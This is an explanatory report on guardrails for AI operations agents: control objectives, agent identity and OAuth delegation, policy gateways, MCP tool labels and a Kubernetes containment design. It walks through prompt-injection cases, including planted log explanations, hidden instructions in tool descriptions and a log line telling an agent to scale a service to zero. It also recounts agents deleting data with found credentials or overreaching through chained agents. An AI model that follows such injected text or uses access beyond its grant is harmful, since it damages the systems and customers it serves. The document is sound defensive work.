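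Uniformity also adds a risk, because a flaw in a gateway that every company used could expose all their agents at once. Something similar happened in 2014, when the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, an encryption library used across much of the web, let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of affected servers. Vendors can reduce this risk if they agree on the format but each write their own software for it, although a mistake in the format would still affect everyone.

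Separate designs are also less independent than they look. In the log experiment by Pasquini and colleagues, filters built separately by Microsoft and Meta both missed every planted diagnosis. Vendors often build on the same few language models, so their designs already share some weaknesses. A common component at least gets more scrutiny, and one repair can fix it for everyone.

### Control objectives

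A control objective states what a control must achieve but leaves the method open. An example is "No agent deletes customer data on its own decision." AWS's agent meets this objective by refusing deletions, customers of Azure SRE Agent can write a rule that blocks delete commands, and a team using Jira could rely on permissions and an approval step. An auditor can check all three against the same objective, regardless of how each product works internally.

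Objectives can also reveal differences that don't show up in a list of features. All three vendors advertise a record of what the agent did. If the objective were that an investigator can tell an agent's changes from a person's, AWS and Azure would apparently meet it, but Jira would not as long as the complaint in its tracker remains accurate.

Critics of this approach expect companies to do the least that satisfies an auditor, and the IBM interviews partly support them. Eleven developers said the consequences of breaking regulations influenced which risks they tackled first. So outside rules do get attention, but fear of a penalty encourages people to look for the easiest way to avoid it. One developer had added a disclaimer to deal with possible wrongdoing by the agent, and admitted, "It's just giving up." Another considered regulatory concerns someone else's job. A team with these attitudes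 could add an approval button that a tired engineer presses forty times a night, then report that a human oversees the agent.

Precisely worded objectives help with this. Of Zorz's respondents, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but 49% said they could audit every action. Most companies that have visibility but can't audit every action would meet an objective that only required "visibility". A better objective would require the company to show every change its agents made on a day the auditor chooses, and who approved each one.

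Some objectives can't be made this concrete. A company can prove that a person approved a rollback, but can hardly prove that they thought about it. Uniform objectives will therefore work better for access and records than for the quality of human judgement, and companies may put their effort into what an auditor can measure.

### Numerical thresholds

Thresholds are numerical limits, such as the largest payment an agent may approve or the longest it may run before a person checks on it. They are attractive because anyone can verify them and they are harder for a company to explain away than principles, but they are also the hardest guardrails to make uniform.

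One developer in the IBM study set a minimum success rate of 80% for an IT agent because they thought anything lower would harm the system more than it helped. Another developer's agent answered questions about credit cards, where mistakes could be costly and were "not tolerable". A shared threshold of 80% would be far too low for the credit card agent, while one strict enough for credit cards could keep the IT agent from running at all, even if engineers can easily undo its errors.

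The same number can have different effects even for similar agents. Microsoft suggests that customers watch an agent in Review mode for two to four weeks before letting it handle familiar incidents alone. A large company might have hundreds of incidents in that time, but the shop might have none and so learn nothing from the wait.

The usual answer is to set common objectives and let each company choose its own thresholds. The standard would require a limit on how many customers an agent can message without approval, and the company would choose the number, record the reason and enforce the limit outside the model. This allows for different tasks, but a company could set a limit too high to ever take effect, or put off setting one. Illumio vice-president Raghu Nandakumara says companies often plan to tighten an agent's access once they understand the agent better, but rarely do. An auditor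 could at least check whether a limit exists and whether it has ever stopped anything, and buyers could ask to see the limit.

Some rules need no numeric threshold and could apply nearly everywhere. According to the documentation Takayama quotes, AWS's agent refuses to change the permission boundaries that constrain it, even if an operator approves. It is hard to think of a ticket or an outage that would justify letting an agent widen its own limits.

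### Tests

Developers need better tests. Ten of the 35 developers at IBM had trouble assessing the risks of their agents. One, whose agent dealt with legal and compliance questions, said there was "almost no way" to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Another couldn't get enough examples from a client's own work. A standard test would not solve these problems, because what counts as a good answer depends on the job.

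Testing a guardrail is easier than testing an agent's judgement. A tester can instruct the agent to delete a storage volume and see whether anything outside the model stops the deletion. The tester doesn't need to know much about the business, and can repeat the test on another vendor's product. Takayama's trials of AWS's directed actions were a small version of this. Published results from the same tests would let buyers compare what each product's controls do, which documentation can't fully show.

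Vendors would prepare for a test they knew in advance, and a perfect score on known attacks, like the log-cleaning defence's, is weak evidence of protection against new ones. Testers would have to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly, which would require funding.

Cost is the most serious objection to mandatory tests because it falls hardest on small companies. Twenty-two of the 35 developers said that controls increased engineering costs, and the costs continue after release as new attacks appear. AWS can spread this work over far more customers than a company of ten people can. Frequent releases add to the cost because a certificate for the whole product would be out of date almost immediately. AWS's list of changes to its agent has twelve entries for October 2026 alone. If every change required a new certificate, large vendors could withstand the delay, but some small ones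 would leave the market, and buyers would have fewer products to compare.

Retesting only the controls that a change affects would make certification cheaper, as would lighter requirements for agents that can do little damage. Free, shared tests might even help small vendors, which would no longer have to write their own. When deciding which risks to work on, nine of the IBM developers considered how hard each would be to fix, including whether a ready-made solution existed, so providing such solutions could lead developers to address more risks. Lee and colleagues spoke to nobody at a small company, so it is unknown whether these benefits would outweigh the cost of certification for small vendors.

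IBM had an AI ethics board and internal governance tools at the time of the interviews, but nine of its developers described agents as too new for established practices, and one said there were "zero resources available". A small vendor is unlikely to have more guidance unless someone else provides it.

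## Whose authority does an agent act under, and how is it limited?

Most limits on an agent work only if the system receiving a request can identify which agent sent it and who gave that agent permission. Many companies' systems can't do this because their agents use a person's login or a shared key. Security engineers propose giving each agent its own identity and a small, temporary share of someone's authority.

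### A borrowed login

The quickest way to connect an agent is to reuse existing access. An engineer at the shop could let the agent use their account, or give it an API key like the token in the PocketOS case. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes both practices as common. Many developers also run agents on their laptops under their own user accounts, so the agent can do whatever the developer can.

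A borrowed login is hard to limit because it has the permissions a person needs for their whole job. If the shop's engineer can delete storage volumes, so can the agent, and the shop can't remove that permission from only one of them. Disabling the login to stop a misbehaving agent would also lock out the engineer who has to fix the outage. API keys typically give anyone who holds them access to all of a service's functions, and NIST notes that companies often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. The PocketOS agent found its token in such a place.

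An agent's actions are also hard to trace. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, explains that services often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had sent it. If the shop's log shows that the engineer rolled back the checkout at 3:04 a.m., an investigator can't tell whether it was the engineer, the agent, or a stranger with a copied key. The engineer could be blamed for the agent's mistake, or could avoid responsibility for their own mistake by saying the agent made it.

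### An identity for the agent

NIST recommends that agents have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them. The shop could then restrict or disable its agent without affecting the engineer's account.

The agent also needs to prove its identity, but a password would be another secret that could leak. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard, lets running software identify itself without one. According to Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, a program presents evidence about its code, the platform it runs on and the system that launched it. A checking service verifies the evidence and issues a short-lived identity document. The document contains a unique identifier, such as "spiffe://shop.example/incident-agent" for the shop's agent. The agent automatically gets a new document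 before the old one expires.

SPIFFE proves that a request comes from the shop's agent. It can't show whether the agent has just read a malicious log entry, because the program's code stays the same whatever the model reads. South suggests adding the model and its version to the identity, which would at least let a service be more cautious with an agent after an update.

SPIFFE also depends on controlling the machines the agent runs on. The company that processes the shop's card payments can't inspect the shop's servers, so it would need some other reason to trust the agent's identity document. South concludes that existing standards work well inside one organisation and much less well between organisations.

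### A credential for one outage

An agent gets its permissions through delegation, not from its identity alone. Most proposals build delegation on OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you approve an app's access to your calendar. Under OAuth, a login server issues a token, a piece of signed text that a program attaches to its requests. The signature lets the receiving system detect whether the token has been altered.

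An extension called token exchange lets a program trade one token for another. The shop's agent would send the login server a token that represents the engineer, proof of its own identity, and a description of the access it wants. The server checks that the engineer has this access and that the agent may act for them. It then returns a new token for this one job, which might contain the following:

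| Field | Content | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| On whose behalf | The engineer on call | The agent gets no permission that the engineer lacks |
| Who is acting | The shop's incident agent | Logs can show the agent and the engineer separately |
| Where it is valid | The deployment system | The storage system would reject it |
| Which tools | Restart; roll back to the previous version | No other kind of change |
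| Which service | The checkout | The rest of the shop stays as it is |
| For what | The 3 a.m. payment alert | No use in a later incident |
| Until when | 3:20 a.m. | A leaked copy is worthless by morning |

The agent would need a second token to read logs, because this one works only at the deployment system. OAuth traditionally describes permissions with short labels such as "deploy", which are too coarse to specify a service or a version. NIST points to a newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that can specify both.

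The receiving system still has to check the fields. The gym's booking software didn't check users' identities when they cancelled bookings, so a token that limited the agent to Bird's own bookings would not have protected the stranger's place on the waiting list. Older systems may not support such tokens. For these, South suggests a gateway that checks the agent's token and then uses the system's ordinary key, so the agent never sees the key.

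A token that expires soon is less useful to a thief. NIST also recommends tokens that work only with a secret key held by the agent, so a stolen token is useless on its own. If PocketOS had used either kind, the token in the unrelated file would probably not have worked. But NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may find and use forgotten credentials, so a company that gives its agents proper identities still has to track down its old credentials.

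Revoking a token early often doesn't take effect immediately, because many services check only the token's signature and expiry time, without asking the login server whether it is still valid. These services will accept a revoked token until it expires, so a short lifetime limits the damage. When the shop retires the agent, it also has to delete the agent's identity, or the agent could request new tokens. South describes a draft extension to SCIM, the standard that companies use to create and remove staff accounts, that would delete the agent's identity from every connected system. In September 2026, NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA finalised guidance for US federal agencies and their cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, as Jadhav (2026) reported in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*.

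Short token lifetimes do little to stop an agent from misusing its own valid token. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, well within the life of a 20-minute token. Long investigations also outlast their tokens, and if the login server renews them automatically, expiry hardly limits the agent, though it still limits anyone who steals a token.

### Delegation while the engineer is asleep

If an incident starts at 3 a.m., the engineer isn't there to delegate authority to the agent. One solution is to delegate it at the start of the shift. The engineer could sign in at 6 p.m. and authorise the agent to restart or roll back the checkout during the night, but only while an alert is open. The login server would still issue a short-lived token for each incident.

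The shop could also give the agent its own permissions, so that it doesn't need to act for a person on each request. The agent can then keep working at night, but its permissions no longer depend on what any particular engineer may do, and the shop has to decide separately who is responsible for the agent. South expects some agents to alternate between acting independently and acting for a user.

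A third method sends the permission request to the engineer's phone. With CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication), an OAuth-based standard, the agent can describe the action it proposes and keep investigating while it waits for an answer. But if the engineer sleeps through the request, the checkout stays down, so the shop would do better to delegate restarts and rollbacks in advance and use phone requests only for riskier changes.

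Delegation also helps when people of different rank share an agent. If a help desk worker asks the shop's agent for a rollback, the login server can refuse because the worker lacks permission. This closes the loophole Microsoft's engineers described. It is less clear what should happen when an engineer and a help desk worker direct the same investigation in a group chat. Limiting the agent to the permissions they have in common would be safe but would block the rollback the engineer wants. South found no popular protocol that handles shared agents.

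### Handing work to a second agent

Suppose the shop's agent asks another agent, which specialises in logs, to search for payment errors. If it passed on its own tokens, the log agent would be able to roll back the release. It should instead exchange them for a token that permits only the search. The log agent's rights for the job are then an intersection of three sets:

*rights for the job = rights the first agent has ∩ rights it passes on ∩ rights the log agent's role allows*

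An intersection contains only what all of its sets share, so rights can shrink along the chain but never grow.

| | Read checkout logs | Read all other logs | Restart or roll back the checkout | Delete a storage volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident agent, for this outage | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Log agent's role | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Log agent, for this job | Yes | No | No | No |

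The log agent's role lets it read every log in the company, but for this job it can read only the checkout logs. In the earlier example, the shop's agent opened a Jira ticket and a second agent cancelled orders with a manager's permissions. Under the same rule, the second agent would have had to refuse, because the shop's agent had no right to cancel orders. Somebody with that right would have had to delegate it, which is safer but slower.

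OAuth doesn't enforce this rule by itself. A token can list the earlier agents in a chain, but under the token exchange standard, services treat that list as information only and base access decisions on the current agent. The login server sets the next agent's permissions, and a badly configured server could grant more than the first agent had. South wrote in October 2025 that chains of agents lacked a clear mechanism for reducing permissions. NIST now points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which would carry the original limits along the whole chain.

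MCP servers are another weak point. MCP originally had no authentication. It now uses OAuth between the agent and the MCP server, but at the time of South's paper it didn't standardise how the server logs in to the system behind it. If the server logs in with its own all-purpose key, the limits on the agent no longer apply in that system.

Identity companies disagree about whether OAuth is the right basis for authorizing agents. SpruceID, which develops digital credentials, asked NIST to test OAuth alongside credentials that themselves grant permission to act, comparing their security, overhead and ability to handle large numbers of agents. Both approaches look sound in theory, so a test would be more useful than further argument.

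### Least privilege without knowing the next step

All of this assumes someone knows which permissions to put in the token. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the February 2026 concept paper for a NIST project, Booth, Fisher and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

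South considers granting permissions to flexible agents in advance to be at odds with least privilege. When a checkout service fails, nobody knows beforehand whether it will need a restart, a rollback, more capacity or a different payment setting. A token that covers all four gives the agent more access than it will use, while a token for only one may leave it unable to fix the fault.

The agent could start with read access and request more once it has a diagnosis, much as AWS's agent does with its directed actions. But NIST warns that frequent requests teach people to click "allow" without thinking. Attackers exploit this habit by sending employees repeated login prompts until someone accepts one. The shop could let software approve the requests, but it would have to write the rules beforehand, which means predicting what kinds of action an outage might require.

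It is easier to predict what the agent will never need. The shop can't list every repair, but it can be fairly sure that no payment failure requires deleting the order records. A realistic version of least privilege would therefore set a fixed upper limit on the agent's access and grant narrower, temporary permissions within it. On most nights the agent would still have some access it didn't need.

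The concept paper raises other questions that are just as practical:

- Should an agent's identity last for one task or for as long as the agent exists?
- Can permissions change automatically when the agent gets a new tool?
- How can an agent convey what it intends to do?
- What happens when an agent combines data from several sources, and the user may see each source but not the combination?

The last of these is a problem even for a read-only agent. Permissions apply to each source separately, so no single request would look wrong.

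Booth and colleagues limit the project to agents inside an organisation and leave outside agents for later. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses to the paper. NIST has since published a summary of them and takes further comments on a rolling basis, according to the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The agency's August post was mainly about bad habits, such as shared logins. On 27 October it published design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth (2026) and three colleagues.

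The main obstacle may be companies' identity systems rather than the standards. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST in March that people expect fine-grained control from systems that are still maturing. A company that hasn't yet sorted out its employees' permissions will struggle to delegate a precise subset of them to an agent.

### Agents that may look but not touch

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports how a scheme of this kind performed in daily use. It describes the access rules for more than 20 agents that help run a major cloud provider's network across hundreds of data centres. The provider is evidently Microsoft, where all six authors work.

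Every request carries the identity of the person who delegated the work, the identity of the agent, and the context, such as the incident that triggered it. The agent gets only the access that all three allow. The request must then pass all five layers of rules.

| Layer | Example from the network | Equivalent at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Must belong to an approved security group | The engineer is on the on-call list |
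| Tool | May use the network map, but not the tool that reaches devices | May use the deployment system, but not the storage system |
| Function | May read device details, but not change settings | May roll back a release, but not publish one |
| Argument | No environment whose name starts with "prod" | Only the checkout, and only the previous version |
| Context | Only during an active incident, at most ten devices | Only while the alert is open, and only one rollback |

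The argument layer, which checks the values inside a request, blocked more requests than any other layer. Malik and colleagues conclude that permission to use a function is too broad by itself. For example, an agent allowed to look up devices could list the entire network by looking up one device at a time.

These checks compare text with patterns, so they are simple but limited. A rule against names that start with "prod" doesn't protect a live database called "orders-main". A list of permitted names is safer because it blocks every other name. Neither kind of rule can express a condition such as "unless the release changed the database", because the request doesn't show whether it did. The researchers acknowledge that patterns can't capture every constraint that depends on meaning.

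Agents in this scheme can't change the core platform or the network devices. When an agent finds a fault there, it recommends a repair, and a playbook (a reviewed and tested script) carries it out. Some production changes also need approval from several people, and an agent can't start that process. These limits are much stricter than the rules for Azure SRE Agent. The difference may be justified, because one wrong setting on a network device can cause an outage for a whole region.

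Playbooks are an exception to the rule that permissions never increase along a chain of delegation, because an agent with read-only access can hand over to a playbook with write access. This is safe only if the playbook limits what can go wrong, whatever the agent has concluded. At the shop, a rollback playbook could confirm that the previous version still works with the current data before changing anything, but that check would not show whether the release had caused the outage.

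Playbooks also partly address NIST's question about unpredictable actions. The agent can investigate freely, while engineers decide in advance which changes it can make. But the agent can't repair a fault if nobody has written a playbook for it.

Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised changes in eight months, but their scheme blocks agents from changing the most sensitive systems, and the count leaves out changes that were authorised but wrong. The scheme blocked all 47 attempts to gain extra privileges that it detected, but the number it missed is unknown. The researchers describe no staged attacks and did not run the same agents under simpler rules for comparison.

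The scheme took 3.2 milliseconds on average to check a request, so speed is no reason to avoid such checks. It refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. The agents performed about 450 operations a day, so this would mean one or two wrongful refusals daily, which seems tolerable unless one blocks a repair during an outage.

Refusals became rarer over the eight months. Malik and colleagues attribute this to agents learning their boundaries, but the teams that own the tools also took over writing the rules in the fourth month. The typical time to change a rule then fell from 5.3 days to 0.8. Some of the drop in refusals could come from teams granting permissions that agents kept asking for. Whether that is good depends on whether the agents needed them.

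The scheme would not suit the shop without changes. It requires the delegating person to have an active session, which the researchers recognise as a problem for incidents outside working hours. It also doesn't fully solve the case where one agent's output becomes another's input. It relies on every tool team knowing enough about security to write good rules, which is a lot to expect of a shop with two or three engineers.

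### Harm with a valid credential

Checks on identity and permissions could have prevented several of the earlier accidents, including those at PocketOS and Replit, but they protect much less against an agent misusing access that it needs. Suppose an attacker plants a false explanation in the shop's logs, as Pasquini and colleagues did in their experiment, and the agent wrongly concludes that the new release broke the checkout. It requests a rollback to the previous version. Every check passes because the token is genuine, the engineer has delegated this action, the service and version are correct, and the alert is still open. The deployment system then removes a release that may have contained an important security fix.

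Permissions still reduce the damage here, since the attacker can't get the agent to delete the order records. The log will also record which agent made the change and under whose authority, but not that the agent acted on false evidence.

Narrower permissions wouldn't solve this, because a harmful rollback and a helpful one can be the same request, and the token doesn't contain the facts about the outage that distinguish them. Similarly, an agent with permission to message customers can send them a false statement, and an agent with permission to issue small refunds can issue thousands of them unless something also checks the sequence of requests.

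South also distinguishes between what an agent may access and how it uses that access. For example, an agent may have good reason to read a customer database, but a separate control can mask names and card numbers before the data reaches the model. That control has to examine each request or response as it happens, so a permission granted at the start of the job can't replace it.

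## How is each tool call checked before it runs?

A token can limit the shop's agent to rolling back the checkout, but the login server issues the token before the agent starts work, so the token can't account for what the agent later reads or how often it tries the same repair. A gateway between the agent and its tools can account for both, because it receives every request before it runs. How much protection the gateway gives depends on which facts its rules use.

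### One rollback, from request to log

At 3:06 a.m. the shop's agent concludes that the new release broke the checkout, and its model produces a request to roll back. The gateway receives the request, confirms who is asking and on whose behalf, and describes the request to the policy engine. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, lists what this description should contain. For the shop, it might look like this:

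| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Agent | The shop's incident agent |
| User | The engineer on call |
| Tool | Roll back a release |
| Arguments | Service: checkout. Version: 41 |
| Session so far | Payment alert open; logs read twice; no changes made |

The policy engine, a program such as Open Policy Agent or Cedar, compares this description with the shop's rules. One of them could read:

```
allow rollback
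when  service is "checkout"
and   version is the release before the current one
```

Version 42 is live, so the request for version 41 satisfies the rule. A request for version 40, or to roll back the search service, matches no rule. In Podala Narasimha's sample policy, the engine refuses any request that no rule allows.

The engine has to get the current version number from the deployment system. If it took the number from the agent's request, an agent that had misread the logs or followed an attacker's instructions could present an old release as the previous one.

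If the engine returns "allow", the gateway forwards the request to a tool server, which holds the credentials for the deployment system. After "deny", the gateway should return an error that gives the reason, so that the agent can look for another repair. After "ask", it holds the request until a person decides. In every case it logs the request and the answer, with an identifier that links the entry to the original alert. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) recommends also keeping numbered versions of the rules in the log. An investigator can then tell which rules applied that night, even if they have since changed.

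These checks work only if the agent has no other route to the tools. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent can connect to little more than the gateway and the language model. That restriction would probably have kept the PocketOS agent from reaching the hosting company.

The policy engine can also fail. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that where regulations require guarantees, a failed engine should stop all agents from acting. This is a sensible default for the shop too, but an outage that takes down the engine would then leave the agent unable to repair anything, so the engineer needs a way into the systems that doesn't depend on the gateway.

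### Harm in an argument

The simplest rule is a list of permitted tools. It would stop the shop's agent from calling the deletion tool, but not from calling a permitted tool with a harmful argument.

Kubernetes is a widely used open-source system that runs copies of a service across a group of machines (a cluster). An agent may need permission to change the number of copies so it can add capacity to a checkout service during a busy sale, but setting the number to zero would take the checkout offline. The same permission allows both, so Podala Narasimha's sample policy checks the number and denies any request for zero copies.

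A rule like this stops only the actions its author thought of. The sample policy doesn't forbid cutting the checkout from forty copies to one, which would probably take it down on a busy night, although a person would have to approve the change in production. A minimum of ten copies would protect the shop better, but somebody has to know that the checkout needs ten.

Rules also contain mistakes. Podala Narasimha recommends that agents make changes freely in development systems and only with approval in production. As printed, the sample policy allows approved changes in production but denies them in development because no rule covers them there. This mistake only blocks useful work, but a rule that wrongly allows a harmful request might go unnoticed until an agent makes one. Kaptein and colleagues suggest first running new rules in a trial mode, in which the engine records its decisions without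 blocking anything.

Argument rules are still worth the trouble, as their record on the cloud network that Malik and colleagues studied suggests.

### Harm in a sequence

A sequence of tool calls can be harmful even when each call is permitted. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. Each step may be a normal part of the agent's job, but together they may leak private data. Checking the email against a list of permitted tools produces the same result whether or not the agent has just read customer records.

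Their solution is to make the history of actions an input to the rule. They write a rule as a function:

`π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1`

*A* is the agent, and *P* is its path, every step it has completed so far. *s\** is the action it proposes next. *Σ* is a shared record of relevant facts about all the company's agents, such as which of them have read confidential data. The function returns the probability that the proposed action would break the rule. A list of permitted tools is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action and always returns 0 or 1.

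For the database example, the company gives each data source a sensitivity score, and the policy engine records the highest score among the sources the agent has read. When the agent proposes to send something outside, the rule divides that score by the scale's maximum. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 4, the product catalogue scores 1 and the customer records score 3.

| What the agent has read | Proposed action | Result |
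|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Email someone outside | 0 |
| Product catalogue | Email someone outside | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| Customer records | Email someone outside | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |
| Customer records | Read the product catalogue | 0 |

The company then decides which results let an action pass, which pause it (for example, to get a person's approval) and which block it and end the task. If it required approval for results of 0.5 or above and blocked actions at 0.9 or above, the agent could email the catalogue to a supplier but would need approval to email anyone after reading the customer records. The rule doesn't depend on the email's content, so it would also pause a harmless email.

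When several rules apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their results into the probability that the action breaks at least one:

*v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × …*

If a second rule, which limits how long a task may run, returns 0.2, the combined result for the email is 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. The formula works less well with many rules. Twenty rules that each return 0.05 give a combined result of 0.64, so the email would need approval even though every rule rated it low risk. Kaptein and colleagues recognise this problem. The formula also assumes the rules are independent. If the same unfamiliar address triggered all twenty, the true probability could still be close to 0.05.

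The individual numbers are uncertain too. In the reference implementation, they indicate how serious a concern is, and nobody has yet compared them with how often agents break the rules. Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules in practice to be yes-or-no conditions on the history, such as "has a person approved this?", which are much easier to check and to explain to an auditor.

The shop's rollback rule needs a condition of this kind. Once the agent has gone from version 42 to version 41, the release before the current one is version 40, so the rule would allow another rollback, and then another. The agent could reach an old release with known security holes one permitted step at a time. The shop can prevent this by adding a line:

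```
and   the agent has not already rolled back for this alert
```

The engine needs to remember only one fact to apply this line, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path before each action.

A rule can also check for a dangerous combination of abilities. The software developer Simon Willison calls one the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, follow them, and send the attacker the data. A strict rule would hold every outgoing message once the agent had accessed private data and been exposed to untrusted content. The shop's agent would do both within its first minute, because the logs contain customers' data and text that customers typed. Holding its messages to customers would be tolerable, since they are rarely urgent.

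Podala Narasimha uses a broader version, in which changing a system counts the same as sending information out. This makes sense for operations agents, which can do great harm without sending anything. But almost every repair would then need approval, because an agent can hardly diagnose an outage without reading logs.

Rules that depend on an agent's earlier calls also require a record of those calls. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions, so a gateway has to work out for itself which requests belong together. The revision describes how requests can carry a trace identifier, which would help the gateway group them. But if the agent supplies the identifier, a compromised agent could send a new one with each request and so appear to have no history. Linking the history to the agent's token would be safer.

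Code that the agent writes is harder to check. If the agent runs a script that reads a database and sends an email, the gateway may receive only one request, to run the script. Kaptein and colleagues list this among the problems their framework doesn't solve. A sandbox with no outside connection would at least stop the script from sending the email.

The framework is conceptual, and its paper reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan also work at Kyvvu, whose product is the reference implementation. Their basic argument is that a rule can't distinguish two identical requests with different histories if it ignores earlier actions, and this doesn't depend on the product.

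### Hard rules and soft rules

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) distinguishes hard rules from soft ones. If an action violates a hard rule, the system stops it or sends it to a person for a decision. Violating a soft rule only produces a warning, which the system weighs with other information before allowing or escalating the action.

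Their examples of hard rules include a limit on payments and a ban on reading files that contain passwords. A soft rule covers writing files outside the approved folders, which is often harmless. The shop could make "never go back further than the previous release" a hard rule, and "avoid rollbacks during a sale" a soft one.

Soft rules often call for judgement, so Cheng and colleagues let a language model assess unclear cases. A model can consider things that are hard to express as a pattern, such as whether a customer message sounds alarming. But text that fooled the agent may also fool the model checking it. A language model also doesn't guarantee the same answer to the same input, which Kaptein and colleagues require of a rule so that an auditor can reproduce its decisions.

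The shop could use both kinds of check if the model could only make a decision stricter. The model could change an "allow" to an "ask", but never a "deny" to an "allow". An attacker who fooled the model could then do only what the fixed rules already permitted.

The distinction between hard and soft rules is also not always clear. Cheng and colleagues class their rule on destructive commands as hard, but a language model helps to evaluate it, so whether its strict consequences apply can depend on the model's output. They have not tested their framework in production or compared it with others.

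### MCP's labels for tools

A rule such as "ask before anything destructive" requires a list of destructive tools. The shop's engineers can easily write one for five tools, but a company that connects its agents to hundreds of tools from different suppliers may prefer to use the suppliers' own labels. MCP defines four optional labels for a tool's behaviour. The table follows the protocol's current schema.

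| Label | What "true" means | Assumed if the label is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy something, as opposed to only adding to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True |

By default, an unlabelled tool counts as one that may destroy things and contact outsiders. But the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers wrote in March that many suppliers omit the labels and that not all programs apply the defaults strictly. The July revision's changelog mentions no changes to the labels.

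Each label's name ends in "hint" because nothing guarantees that it is true. A supplier can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. Under the Model Context Protocol schema, programs should never base decisions about tools on labels from untrusted servers. The labels are therefore most useful for tools that a company runs or has examined, where they save work but don't provide protection. The protocol's maintainers recommend using the labels as one input to a policy engine and relying on controls such as sandboxes and network limits for guarantees.

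Even accurate labels leave out a lot. A label describes the tool, not the individual call, so the function that sets the number of copies has the same label whether the agent asks for fifty or zero. No label shows that a tool reads private data, which the shop's log tool does. By March there were five open proposals for new labels or similar features, including one on trust and sensitivity that GitHub and OpenAI co-wrote after running MCP in production. A working group is also considering labels for the results that tools return.

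The label for repeated calls depends on how the tool is designed. If the shop's rollback tool takes a version number, repeating a request for version 41 changes nothing. If the tool goes back one release per call, an agent that repeats a request because the reply was lost will roll the shop back two releases.

The July revision also lets a tool's supplier mark certain arguments, such as the name of the service, for copying into the header of the request, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). This could help gateways check those arguments, because they can read them without opening the rest of the request. The protocol defines an error for headers that don't match the request itself. Without a check for mismatches, an agent could name one service in the header and a different one in the request that the tool carries out.

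The same page recommends that a person always be able to deny tool calls. This is a "should" rather than a "must" in the specification, so an agent running unattended overnight can still comply with the protocol.

### A design for Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha's design, published in October 2026, combines many of these checks for agents that operate Kubernetes clusters. Narasimha assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and examines what the surrounding systems would still prevent.

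An MCP server describes its tools in ordinary language, and the model reads these descriptions to decide which tool to use. A malicious supplier can hide instructions in them, or can offer an innocent description until the company approves the tool and then change it. When the company approves a tool, the gateway records a fingerprint of its description, which is a short code computed from the text. Even a small edit changes the fingerprint, and the gateway then blocks the server until someone has reviewed it.

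This doesn't catch a tool that behaves differently behind the same description, or a description that was malicious from the start and got past the reviewer. Harmless edits also trigger it. If the supplier of the shop's rollback tool rewords a sentence in the description overnight, the agent may be left without that tool.

The design also treats all tool output as untrusted. The gateway can limit the length of a result, remove formatting that attackers use to hide instructions, and mark where the text came from so that the agent receives it as quoted text. Podala Narasimha expects these measures to reduce but not eliminate prompt injection.

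The design therefore splits the agent into a reader and a planner. The reader summarises the logs and has read-only tools and no outside connection. The planner proposes repairs but never reads the raw logs. An attacker's text can then reach the planner only through the reader's summary, which makes it harder for the attacker to give the planner instructions. The summary is meant to explain the outage, so a false explanation could still get through.

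Every tool that acts on the cluster also has a version that only proposes the change. For a rollback, the agent could open a pull request, which is a suggested edit to the files that describe what should be running. A person reviews the edit and accepts it, and other software then applies it. This leaves a record and makes the change easy to reverse. Podala Narasimha sets the agent's freedom according to the type of tool and where the agent uses it:

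| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person has to accept it |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Denied |

These limits are stricter than the shop's rule, which allows a rollback in production without approval. Under them, as with AWS's agent, the checkout would stay down until an engineer accepted the repair.

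Kubernetes then checks each change again against its own rules when it arrives. Podala Narasimha works through an attack in which a log line contains an instruction to free capacity by scaling the checkout to zero. The planner should receive this text only as a quotation. If the planner makes the request anyway, the gateway denies it. If the gateway is misconfigured and lets the request through, Kubernetes rejects the change.

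The repeated check protects against a faulty gateway or a stolen token, but not against harm that nobody foresaw, because both sets of rules forbid the same actions. An attacker who asked for one copy instead of zero would get past both, and the outcome would depend on the person who approves changes. Podala Narasimha accepts that rules can't determine whether a permitted action is wise.

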